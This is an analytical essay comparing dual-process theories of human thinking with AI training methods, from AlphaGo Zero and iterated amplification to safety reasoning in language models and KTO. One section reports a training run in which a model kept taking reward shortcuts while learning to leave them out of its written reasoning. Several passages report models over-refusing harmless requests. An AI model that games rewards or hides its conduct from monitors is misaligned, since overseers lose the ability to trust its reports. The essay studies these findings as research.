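The evidence for two kinds of thinking is fairly good, at least as defenders of the distinction define them. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, describe experiments in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Participants accepted 71% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but only 10% when it was not. Under time pressure, or while holding something else in memory, people rely even more on believability and less on logic. If these conditions only made the task harder,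 we would expect people to guess more, not to favor answers based on believability. Evans and Stanovich also cite brain imaging, and the finding that intelligence predicts success on problems that require deliberation much better than on those that intuition can solve.

They define the two kinds narrowly. Type 1 processes run automatically when triggered. Type 2 processes use working memory, which holds the few things a person is currently thinking about, and let people reason about imaginary situations. Other features, such as speed and consciousness, often accompany one type or the other but aren't essential to it. Anthony and colleagues' description of System 2 as "slow, conscious, explicit and rule-based" consists largely of these inessential features. Tree search does resemble Type 2 thinking in one important way, because it evaluates positions that haven't occurred. But it runs 10,000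 simulations in about a third of a second, which no human working memory could do.

The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh think the whole typology should be abandoned. *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) argues that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control occur together in two clusters. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. According to Melnikoff and Bargh's analysis, quoted in the blog post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, this first answer is uncontrollable, because no experiment has got people to produce a different one, but also intentional, because it occurs only to someone trying to solve the problem. It therefore has one feature from each cluster.

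Evans, Stanovich and three other psychologists replied that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference. Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a defining feature which correlates with nothing else can't generate predictions, and quoted passages in which their opponents still listed correlated features. This is a good objection to anyone who gives up all the correlations, but Evans and Stanovich do predict some of them under stated conditions. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, report that researchers still disagree about whether the two processes form distinct and coherent systems.

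De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes a different assumption, which he calls exclusivity, that some responses, such as the correct answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, come only from deliberation. In the experiments he reviews, participants first answer under time pressure, often while also doing a memory task, and then answer again without a time limit. Most participants who end with the correct answer had already given it the first time. In another large study, conditions that hindered deliberation lowered accuracy on classic reasoning problems only from 62% to 52%. De Neys concedes that such experiments cannot strictly refute exclusivity, because they cannot rule out a little quick deliberation.

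Researchers who study mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe, objected in a commentary that exclusivity does hold in their field. They cite an experiment by Low and Watts in which three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults watched a character with a false belief. When the belief was about an object's location, all three groups looked where the character would go. When it was about the object's identity, all three looked in the wrong place, although spoken answers improved with age as usual. The fast process that directs the eyes seems unable to reach a conclusion that slower thinking can. They add that practice may let *some* fast process reach a conclusion that once required deliberation, but this doesn't identify which process.

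Expert iteration is closer to De Neys's view than to the older theory. The network has to learn to produce the moves that the search discovered, which it couldn't do if only deliberation could produce them. De Neys also proposes that responses that at first require deliberation become intuitive through practice, and Evans and Stanovich count well-practised rules as Type 1. Both papers cite earlier research on automatic skills, which supports the part of the loop in which slow thinking trains fast thinking.

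It doesn't support the rest of the loop, in which better intuition improves later deliberation. In De Neys's model, strong intuitions can even prevent deliberation. He suggests measuring uncertainty as

U = 1 − |strength of one intuition − strength of the other|

and proposes that people deliberate only when U passes a threshold. Two intuitions with strengths 0.6 and 0.5 give an uncertainty of 0.9, which may be enough. If practice changes the strengths to 0.9 and 0.2, uncertainty falls to 0.3 and the person may simply answer. The Hex program has no such switch. It searches every position with 10,000 simulations, however confident the network is.

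The claim about people therefore belongs mainly to research on expertise, not to the dual-process debate. To test it, two groups of Hex players could study the same positions for the same number of hours, one through long analysis and the other through many quick decisions with feedback. If long analysis did not produce better first impressions than quick decisions did, or if better first impressions did not lead to better analysis afterwards, the loop would describe human learning poorly.

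### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It describes AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go trained by almost the same cycle. A network guides a tree search of 1,600 simulations per move, the program plays itself, and training brings the network's move choices closer to the search's. Neither team could have copied the basic idea from the other's paper, because Anthony and colleagues published their first version after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared.

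AlphaGo Zero's network also estimates who will win. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win and −1 for a defeat) and v is the network's prediction of it, so the first term penalizes bad predictions. In the second term, which is summed over all moves, π is the share of the search's simulations that went to a move and p is the network's probability for that move. This term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's shares. The last term penalizes large parameters.

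Silver and colleagues justify this as a form of policy iteration, citing a 1960 book on dynamic programming. A policy is a rule for choosing a move in every position. Policy iteration alternates between working out how well the current policy does and changing it wherever another move would do better. Suppose a policy chooses a move that wins 40% of the time against a fixed opponent, and a different move, followed by the same policy, would win 55%. Switching to the better move makes the policy stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, the network stores the improvements that the search finds.

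The procedure is only approximate with a neural network and a changing opponent, and a new network may be worse than the old one. Silver and colleagues therefore required each new network to win more than 55% of 400 test games before it could replace the old one. The mathematics gives a reason to expect improvement, but the evidence for it comes from the program's games. After three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

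Psychology had no part in the justification. The paper doesn't mention dual-process theory, and the closest items in its reference list are two papers on brain-inspired circuits and networks, which it cites for standard components. Its human comparisons are incidental, such as the description of AlphaGo as "its own teacher". McDermott advised renaming a program's parts to see what remains of the argument, and AlphaGo Zero comes close to doing this for expert iteration. It leaves out the names System 1 and System 2 and justifies the algorithm with a different argument.

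AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. Beginners at Go soon learn about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but the program mastered them only late in training. A second network, which DeepMind trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves more accurately (54% against 49%), but AlphaGo Zero played much better. These differences don't refute Anthony and colleagues' claim, because two learners could share a loop and still learn different things in a different order. But they show that the loop can succeed without making a program play more like people.

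AlphaGo Zero had a much deeper network than the Hex program and used roughly 100,000 times as much computation in training. It evaluated positions with the network alone, while the Hex program also played simulated games to the end. These differences make it hard to compare the programs' strength, but they don't affect the comparison of the two arguments, because the central cycle is the same.

### From winning games to answering questions

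On the day the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). The post suggests that if powerful AI systems resemble AlphaGo Zero, a safe version of its training method might solve much of the problem of aligning them.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose iterated amplification for tasks whose results people can't judge directly, such as the design of a city's transit system. Raters can say which of two short answers they prefer, but they may have to wait ten years to learn whether a transit plan worked. In iterated amplification, a person with several copies of the model takes the place of expert iteration's tree search. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines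 the answers. The researchers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), where Amp(M) is a person answering questions with M's help.

At first the model answers at random, so it doesn't help the person. Once it has learned to copy the person's answers to easy questions, it can help the person answer slightly harder ones, and so on. If every question splits into three and this continues for ten levels, the final answer depends on the answers to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of the simplest questions. No person could work through them all, but the model needs to learn only one level at a time.

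The success in games supports some of the assumptions behind this plan. It shows that a network can learn from a target that improves along with it, and that a fast system can absorb much of what a slow one discovers. The fast system doesn't absorb everything, even in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. Iterated amplification can tolerate such a gap as long as each round still improves the model.

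Iterated amplification assumes that people can reliably supply the improvement, and expert iteration's results in games don't support that assumption. Tree search improves on the network because the rules of Hex and Go determine who has won every simulated game. Iterated amplification has no such outside standard, since what counts as a good answer depends on how the person divides the question and weighs the parts. OpenAI drew the same distinction when it announced iterated amplification, saying that the method has to build a training signal, whereas expert iteration strengthens one that already exists.

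Christiano and colleagues tested the plan on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where a particular item would be after up to 63 shuffles. It could split this question into easier ones, for example by finding the item's place after 16 shuffles and then applying another 16 to get its place after 32. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

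This is good evidence that the cycle can work without a score for the final answer. But a short program, rather than a person, split the questions, and it could look up correct answers to the simplest ones, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can break up real problems in this way. To support that idea, they use another comparison with people, that organisations often outperform individuals. They add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no conflicting interests and need to do only slightly better than a single copy. The argument is reasonable, but an organisation can usually check some of its decisions against results, such as sales or accidents, and the method is meant for tasks where such checks come too late.

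Games also can't test whether the model keeps the person's aims as it becomes more capable. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often don't distinguish capability from alignment in Go, where they measure success only by games won. In principle, a weak player could be trying hard to win, while a strong one could be aiming for some other pattern on the board. AlphaGo Zero's training rewards winning directly, so we can learn little from its victories about a system that has to infer its goal from how a person divides questions. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* considered the imitation step the hardest part to make safe, since ordinary training to copy a trustworthy team doesn't guarantee a trustworthy copy.

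Christiano and colleagues left "a convincing demonstration" on real tasks to future work. Two years later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* still treated iterated amplification as a proposal, and added that a person helped by the model would regularly oversee it during training. The 2018 puzzles test the mechanics of the loop. To test its value for alignment, people would need to divide questions they couldn't answer alone, and researchers would need an independent way to check the final answers.

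### What a second route to a method shows

Suppose psychologists found that deep study does not improve a player's intuition. Both programs would play as well as before, and the argument from policy iteration would be unaffected. The psychology is therefore not needed to justify expert iteration, and AlphaGo Zero makes this much easier to see.

Search matters to the algorithm's performance, but it doesn't need a psychological justification. Removing it from AlphaGo Zero lowers the program's rating by 2,130 Elo points, yet the program's designers didn't include it because of an analogy to human deliberation. Someone who knew only the Hex paper, in which Anthony and colleagues call search their analogue of System 2, might wrongly conclude from such an ablation that the method depends on dual-process theory.

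It is harder to say whether psychology helped anyone *find* the algorithm. Anthony and colleagues write that dual-process theory motivated their work, which may well be true. But they also describe expert iteration as an extension of imitation learning and explain its connection to policy iteration, so they had more than one way to reach it. DeepMind had less to work out, because earlier versions of AlphaGo already combined networks with tree search during play, and the new step was to use that search in training. A team without that earlier work might have learned more from thinking about human players.

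## Reasoning models as slow thinkers: tests of the comparison

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary words, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers often describe the change from earlier chatbots to reasoning models as a move from System 1 to System 2, and some infer that a model that thinks first will also behave more safely. Researchers can test this inference more directly than psychologists can test a claim about human deliberation, because they can turn off a model's reasoning, cut it short, or inspect the network's internal state while it reasons.

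Any gain in safety also has two simpler explanations. First, a transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning runs its network 500 more times before it answers, and it can draw on what it has written. That extra computation might produce the gain without a second kind of thinking. Second, the examples developers use to teach a model to reason about safety may contain rules and distinctions that its earlier training left out.

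### Teaching a model to reason about safety

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models. Developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They place the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy before each request, have the model reason and answer, and then delete the policy from the transcript. Fine-tuning on these transcripts teaches the model to recall the policy and reason about it without being given the text. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model given the policy scores the model's answers.

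OpenAI says earlier models failed because they "must respond instantly", with no time to work through borderline cases, and because they had to infer the rules from labelled examples, as the policy text never appeared in their training. Deliberative alignment changes both conditions at once. OpenAI reports that its o1 model gave less harmful help than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and was also more willing to answer harmless requests. The second result matters because any model can avoid harmful answers by refusing everything.

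*STAR-1* (2025) follows the same approach with only 1,000 training examples. It defines policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to apply them to requests.

Other researchers start from psychology. In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that people decide better when System 2 reviews the conclusions of System 1. They applied their approach, which they call System 2 alignment, to three small models that don't normally reason at length. GPT-4o, given a safety policy, wrote step-by-step analyses of harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers kept only the analyses that reached the right verdict. After fine-tuning on these, Llama3-8B handled 90.5% of harmful test requests safely, up from 76.7%, and answered 90.5% of harmless ones, up from 79%.

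Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *STAIR*, compare the direct refusals of ordinary chatbots to System 1 and propose to replace them with System 2 thinking. STAIR first fine-tunes a model on reasoning that GPT-4o wrote, then runs a cycle much like expert iteration, with a tree search over reasoning steps instead of moves. No rules of a game decide which answer is best, so the model rates its own final answers for helpfulness (H) and safety (S), both between −1 and 1, and the search combines the ratings:

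reward = S × H + 2S

A safe answer gets a reward of up to 3 if it is helpful and 1 if it is a useless refusal. An unsafe answer gets −1 if it is useless and −3 if it is as helpful as possible, so competent help with something harmful gets the largest penalty. After three rounds, Llama-3.1-8B's score on StrongReject, which tests how well models withstand requests worded to get past their safety training, had risen from 0.41 to 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the best rival method. The model also became more helpful on a general test, where judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's 39% of the time, up from 26%.

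Only System 2 alignment and STAIR appeal to dual-process theory. OpenAI's complaint about instant answers resembles the theory but relies only on the weaker claim that a model does better when it works through more steps before answering. Even in the two papers that cite the theory, deleting every reference to it would not change the training code. The methods might instead depend on the reasoning itself, and the researchers' own comparisons give some evidence on whether they do.

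### Reasoning without lessons, and lessons without reasoning

The simplest way to get slow thinking from a language model is to prompt it to reason step by step. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, its score on school mathematics rose from 85.6% to 87.1%, but its StrongReject safety score fell from 0.41 to 0.38. Wang and colleagues tried a similar prompt on three models. The share of harmful requests handled safely rose from 19% to 27% for Mistral-7B, but fell from 39% to 31% for Qwen-7B and from 77% to 75% for Llama3-8B. These prompts should have helped more if deliberation alone made models safer.

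Zhang and colleagues tested four specialised reasoning models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. These refused only 26% to 34% of the plainly harmful requests on a test called XSTest, while the ordinary chat version of Llama refused 88%. This shows that a model can be good at reasoning and poor at refusing. It doesn't prove that reasoning is harmful, because the reasoning models may have lost the chat version's safety training or never had it. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the four on reasoning about safety policies, their own small-scale version of deliberative alignment, and refusals rose to 78% and 79%.

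Testing the opposite case, lessons without reasoning, requires a matched baseline. Wang and colleagues came close by fine-tuning a second copy of each model on the same requests with plain answers. They averaged the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely and the share of harmless ones that it answered:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Plain answers | Answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
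| Mistral-7B | 55% | 75% | 88% |
| Qwen-7B | 65% | 79% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B | 78% | 76% | 91% |

Training on answers with reasoning helped two models considerably and the third not at all. But the answers without reasoning came from the original dataset, while GPT-4o wrote the ones with reasoning using a safety policy, and the researchers discarded its mistakes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from GPT-4o's answers being better, rather than from the reasoning. A stricter baseline would use GPT-4o's final answers with the reasoning removed.

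STAIR's first stage has the same weakness, because GPT-4o again wrote the reasoning. The ablations of its later stages vary the training data. Three passes over the first batch of search results gave a StrongReject score of 0.67, a single round on all the prompts gave 0.73, and three rounds with new search results each round gave 0.88. Since every version reasons before answering, the difference between 0.67 and 0.88 comes from the training data.

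OpenAI's comparison is the hardest to interpret. Unlike GPT-4o, o1 has learned the policy text and reasons before it answers, and the two models also differ in general ability. Any of these differences could have made o1 safer.

### Two networks against one

None of these methods gives a model a structurally separate second system, since the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a design with two parts. It cites dual-process theory, and evidence that the brain handles deliberate control and habit in partly distinct regions, as reasons to expect that separating the two jobs would help.

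In this design, one network, the Base, reads the text and predicts the next token. A second network, the Coprocessor, reads the Base's internal record of the text and produces 16 latent tokens, which are unreadable strings of numbers that take the place of words. The Base then uses these tokens to make its prediction. Luyang Liu and four co-authors published the original version in 2024. They compared it with the Base before the extra training, so their two-part system had also been trained on far more data. Coda-Forno and colleagues added two fairer baselines. One was the Base alone, trained further on the same amount of text, and the other was a single network with 16 latent tokens of its own.

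They also tried two ways of improving communication between the parts. In the first, the Coprocessor could influence every layer of a Base whose parameters stayed fixed. In the second, they trained both networks together. These are the average scores on five standard tests of general knowledge and common sense:

| System | GPT-2 | Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, more training | 47.5% | 40.7% |
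| One network with latent tokens | 48.1% | 40.7% |
| Two networks, original design | 44.8% | 42.8% |
| Two networks, Base fixed | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Two networks, trained together | 48.5% | 49.4% |

On GPT-2, the best two-part system beat the single network with latent tokens by only 0.4 points, and the original design did worse than training the Base for longer. On Qwen-3, the best two-part system led by 8.7 points. This lead is weaker support for the design than it looks, because the two-part system has about twice as many parameters. Further training had also made Qwen-3 itself worse at these tests, so some of the lead may reflect damage to the baselines.

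To test whether the design helps beyond adding parameters, Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a single GPT-2 with 254 million parameters, about as many as the two parts have together. They compared the systems on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely tokens). The single network had the lower perplexity. The comparison was a little unfair to the two-part system, because its Coprocessor started from random parameters and was paired with a Base that was already trained. The comparison also measured only perplexity, and it used only GPT-2 because training a Qwen-3 of twice the size from scratch would have cost too much. So nobody knows how much of the 8.7-point lead a larger single network would match.

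If the Coprocessor does the slow thinking, its advantage should be clearest on problems that need several steps. With GPT-2, the two-part system solved 31.5% of grade-school mathematics problems and the single network with latent tokens solved 26.5%, but with Qwen-3 the two designs scored 38.6% and 38.5%. Adding latent tokens kept lowering perplexity, which improved prediction in general, but it did little for reasoning, since answers to mathematics problems became no more reliable.

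The researchers also checked whether the latent tokens served different functions. For each pair, they measured how much of the variation in one token lay along the directions in which the other varied. A value near 1 means the two are largely redundant. The average was 0.99 after general training and 0.91 after training on mathematics. When the researchers added a penalty for this overlap, accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, rose from 51.1% to 62.6%. The same penalty worsened general language prediction and did not improve results on grade-school mathematics. This is the paper's best evidence that a division of labour can help, but the division is among the latent tokens, and someone could try to produce it inside a single network too.

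### When a reasoning model decides to refuse

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined the internal workings of four models that reason in words and have publicly available parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They tested the models on thousands of harmful requests and of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and used the votes of four classifiers to determine whether each final answer was a refusal.

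They first tested how early the outcome can be predicted. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the final decision from the network's internal state at the first token of the reasoning. They report its accuracy as AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a random request the model will refuse than to a random request it will answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. A second probe that saw only which word came first did little better than chance, so the signal was in the network's internal state rather than in that word. The signal appeared abruptly as the network finished reading the request.

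A good prediction doesn't mean that the decision is final. A weather forecast can be right 90% of the time without causing the rain, and on a stricter measure, which requires a yes-or-no verdict, the probe was right only 76% to 88% of the time. Ri and colleagues therefore intervened on the reasoning as well. They generated eight chains of thought for each request, cut them off at various points, and produced eight final answers from each fragment. If q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals, then

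variability = 4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the eight answers split evenly, 0.44 when seven agree, and 0 when all eight do. Eight coin tosses would average 0.875. Given only the first fifth of the reasoning, the models averaged less than 0.2, and the average fell further as the fragments grew longer. Most of the text after the first fifth didn't affect the decision. But this test alone can't rule out that the model reaches its decision during that first fifth of the reasoning.

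The researchers addressed that possibility by switching the reasoning off. They generated 32 answers to each request with reasoning and 32 without, then compared the majority decisions. Between 70% and 97% of these decisions stayed the same. Where they changed, three of the models became more willing to answer requests, including harmful ones, and GPT-OSS-20B became more inclined to refuse them, including harmless ones. No model improved on both kinds of request. Reasoning mostly shifted the models' general caution rather than helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones, as a safe and useful model must.

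Yet the text often reads like deliberation. In 15% to 34% of the chains, the model's sentences switched from favouring refusal to favouring an answer, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off just before and just after each switch and generated 100 answers from each point. In about 74% of cases the outcome was already fixed before the switch, with at least 95 of the 100 answers agreeing. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. The rest changed the odds of refusal, nearly always in the direction the new sentences favoured, so the models' deliberation does sometimes affect the outcome.

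Some of these early decisions are sensible. A request for a cake recipe needs no debate, and Ri and colleagues say that an early decision isn't a failure when the case is clear. They cite two studies in which researchers could read a model's answers from its first tokens on easy reasoning problems, but much less well on hard ones. Ri and colleagues, however, took their own requests from difficult tests, on which the models made many mistakes. Before any added safety training, Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful requests. It made many wrong first decisions, and reasoning rarely corrected them. The four models are of moderate size, and much larger ones may behave differently. The study also covers only refusal, not other parts of safety such as honesty.

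De Neys found that people, too, often have their final answer before they deliberate. A defender of the comparison could cite this similarity, but it would also remove the reason for expecting deliberation to make the models safer.

### How OpenAI's gains could still be real

OpenAI found that o1 improved on both harmful and harmless requests, while Ri and colleagues found no such improvement from reasoning in any of their four models. These results are compatible because OpenAI compared models with different training, whereas Ri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in models that were already trained. Fine-tuning on thousands of careful analyses might teach a model to recognise a harmful request on reading it. In that case, the training would have made the model safer, and the reasoning it writes for each new request would add little.

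Ri and colleagues also retrained their four models with six published methods, including STAIR and STAR-1. The results for three of the models were:

| Model and measure | Before | STAIR | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: complied with harmful | 86.9% | 53.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B: refused harmless | 6.0% | 45.3% | 45.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning: complied with harmful | 47.3% | 47.5% | 35.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning: refused harmless | 38.5% | 38.8% | 45.3% |
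| GPT-OSS-20B: complied with harmful | 26.5% | 26.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B: refused harmless | 44.9% | 68.6% | 14.8% |

Qwen3-8B became much safer under both methods, but it also began to refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. On Olmo-3, the fourth model, refusals of harmless requests rose from 21% to 38% with STAIR and to 50% with STAR-1. These increases cast some doubt on the original results for STAIR, because the safety tests that Zhang and colleagues used always counted a refusal in the model's favour and so could not detect refusals of harmless requests.

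The retest also has a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues designed STAIR for ordinary chat models and it may not suit models that already have their own way of reasoning. The rise from 26.5% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B with STAR-1 suggests that training on another model's reasoning can undo existing safety training. None of this reproduces how OpenAI, a far larger developer, trained o1 with reinforcement learning.

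The wording of a model's reasoning does have some influence on its behavior. Ri and colleagues tested methods that insert safety reminders into the chain of thought as the model writes it. With the reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning complied with about 32% of harmful requests, down from 47%, but refused more than 70% of harmless ones, up from 38.5%. Its reasoning also changed direction less often. The reminders worked like an instruction to be careful and did not make the model weigh one request against another.

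### Penalising what a model writes

Even when reasoning affects the answer, the text may be a poor record of what the model is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental experiment on this. In one small training run, separate from Google's released models, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

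According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took but failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scoring, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the increase in omissions.

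*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run also bears on the comparison with slow thinking. If the written reasoning were the process that controls the model's behaviour, training the model to stop writing about shortcuts should have made it take fewer. Instead, the model kept taking them and wrote about them less. But at the end of the run, nearly two thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the written reasoning, so the link between the reasoning and the behaviour had weakened but not disappeared. This was also a single small run, on tasks unrelated to refusing requests.

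### A second system, more computation or better examples

Training data is the best-supported explanation of the gains. Prompting for reasoning did little for safety, and skilled reasoning models refused few harmful requests until they were trained on suitable examples. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) add evidence from 42 pairs of models, in which a student learned from examples written by a teacher that was good at reasoning. The student's safety depended on the teacher, but the largest and safest teachers did not always produce the safest students.

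The students learned to write reasoning like the teacher's but sometimes gave unsafe answers after it. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's internal state with that of the same model before the training, and the two were more alike when the answer was unsafe. The old behaviour had persisted despite the new style of reasoning. Fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour on some requests more than on others, which explains the result without psychology, even if a person who has learned to sound thoughtful may be in a similar position.

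More computation can help when there is a way to choose between the results. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal state least resembled the old model's. On average this cut the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35%, depending on the test, but somewhat reduced general ability. Zhang and colleagues raised STAIR's StrongReject score from 0.88 to 0.94 by having the model generate several possible next steps and using a trained scorer to pick the best. Both improvements came from a way of telling good answers from bad ones, which a longer chain of thought doesn't provide by itself.

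There is little evidence so far for a second system. The two-network GPT-2 performed worse than a single network of the same size, at least on perplexity, and written deliberation seldom reversed a model's first inclination. The rare turns that did change the outcome are the most promising sign, and Ri and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that reward them.

A better experiment would fine-tune two copies of one model on the same requests and final answers, but include the reasoning for only one. Researchers would then test each copy with reasoning, without it, and with meaningless filler of the same length. If the copy trained on the reasoning stayed safer when it answered immediately, the benefit would come from the training examples. If filler worked as well as reasoning, the extra computation would be enough to explain the benefit. The comparison with slow thinking would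 gain support if reasoning beat filler mainly on requests where the model's immediate answer was wrong, and if it corrected mistaken refusals as well as mistaken help.

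## Training objectives taken from studies of choice and empathy

Dual-process theory has inspired methods that change what a model does before it answers. Other researchers have used psychology to design the loss, the quantity that training reduces. One group started from research on how people choose between gambles, and another from research on empathy. A loss is a formula, so its designers can test each part by removing it. The first group did this in detail, while the second has yet to rule out some simpler explanations of its results.

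### How people value gains and losses

Prospect theory is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they own now. In the 1992 version of the theory, an outcome z has the following value relative to a reference point z₀:

value of a gain = (z − z₀)^α

value of a loss = −λ × (z₀ − z)^α

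Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and λ by asking people what guaranteed sum they would find as attractive as a given gamble for money. Individual estimates varied around medians of 0.88 for α, which sets the curvature of the value function, and 2.25 for λ, which sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain.

With these values, a gain of $100 is worth about 58 units and a gain of $200 about 106, which is less than twice as much. A loss of $100 is worth about −129. A typical person who gave equal weight to heads and tails would risk losing $100 on a coin toss only for a chance to win about $250.

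The formula describes choice with an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the reference point and flattens towards large gains and large losses. The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, a separate feature called loss aversion.

Loss aversion has held up fairly well, though its size is disputed. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 questions in 19 countries and found most of the same patterns, some of them weaker. A 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 published estimates of λ and found an average of just under 2. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues estimated it at about 1.3 from a smaller set of data on risky choices.

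### From gambles to a training loss

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) turned the value function into a loss for language models, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It compared this loss mainly with direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. KTO needs only single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and these labels are cheaper to collect.

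The derivation begins by replacing money. Training starts with two copies of a model. One changes during training, and the other, the reference model, stays fixed. The outcome of an answer y to a prompt x is

r = ln (probability of y in the trained model ÷ probability of y in the reference model)

If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is ln 2, or about 0.69. If training has halved it, r is −0.69.

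KTO next sets a reference point, z₀, equal to the average of r over the answers that the trained model would itself produce. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. If the model makes a good answer more probable by shifting its behaviour in general, z₀ also rises and the model gains little, so it has to learn what distinguishes the good answer. Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

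Ethayarajh and colleagues then replaced the power function, because the exponent α made training numerically unstable. They used the logistic function σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which has a similar S shape but levels off at 0 and 1. A constant β, usually 0.1, determines how quickly it levels off. They also split λ into two weights, one for desirable answers (λ_D) and one for undesirable ones (λ_U):

value of a desirable answer = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))

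value of an undesirable answer = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The loss is the average of each example's weight minus its value. Suppose r is 3, z₀ is 1, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1. A desirable answer then has a value of σ(0.2), or about 0.55, so its weight minus its value is about 0.45. Making the answer more probable would reduce that difference.

Quite a lot changed between the theory and the loss:

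| | Prospect theory (1992) | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Money | Logarithm of a probability ratio |
| Reference point | For example, present wealth | Average outcome of the model's own answers |
| Curve | Power function, α = 0.88 | Logistic function |
| Weight of losses relative to gains | 2.25 | 1 by default |
| Distorted view of probabilities | Included | Left out |

Even the weights have a somewhat different meaning in KTO than in prospect theory. Prospect theory applies λ to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO assigns weights by label, so a desirable answer keeps the weight λ_D even when its outcome is below z₀. The researchers also use the weights to correct for imbalanced data, which is unrelated to loss aversion. When they discarded 90% of the desirable examples from one dataset, they set λ_D to 13.33 so that the undesirable examples would not outweigh the remaining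 desirable ones. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

### Which parts of KTO matter

To test the design, the researchers trained a model called Zephyr-β-SFT with different versions of the loss. GSM8K is a test of grade-school mathematics and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Version | GSM8K | BBH |
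|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, full method | 53.5 | 52.6 |
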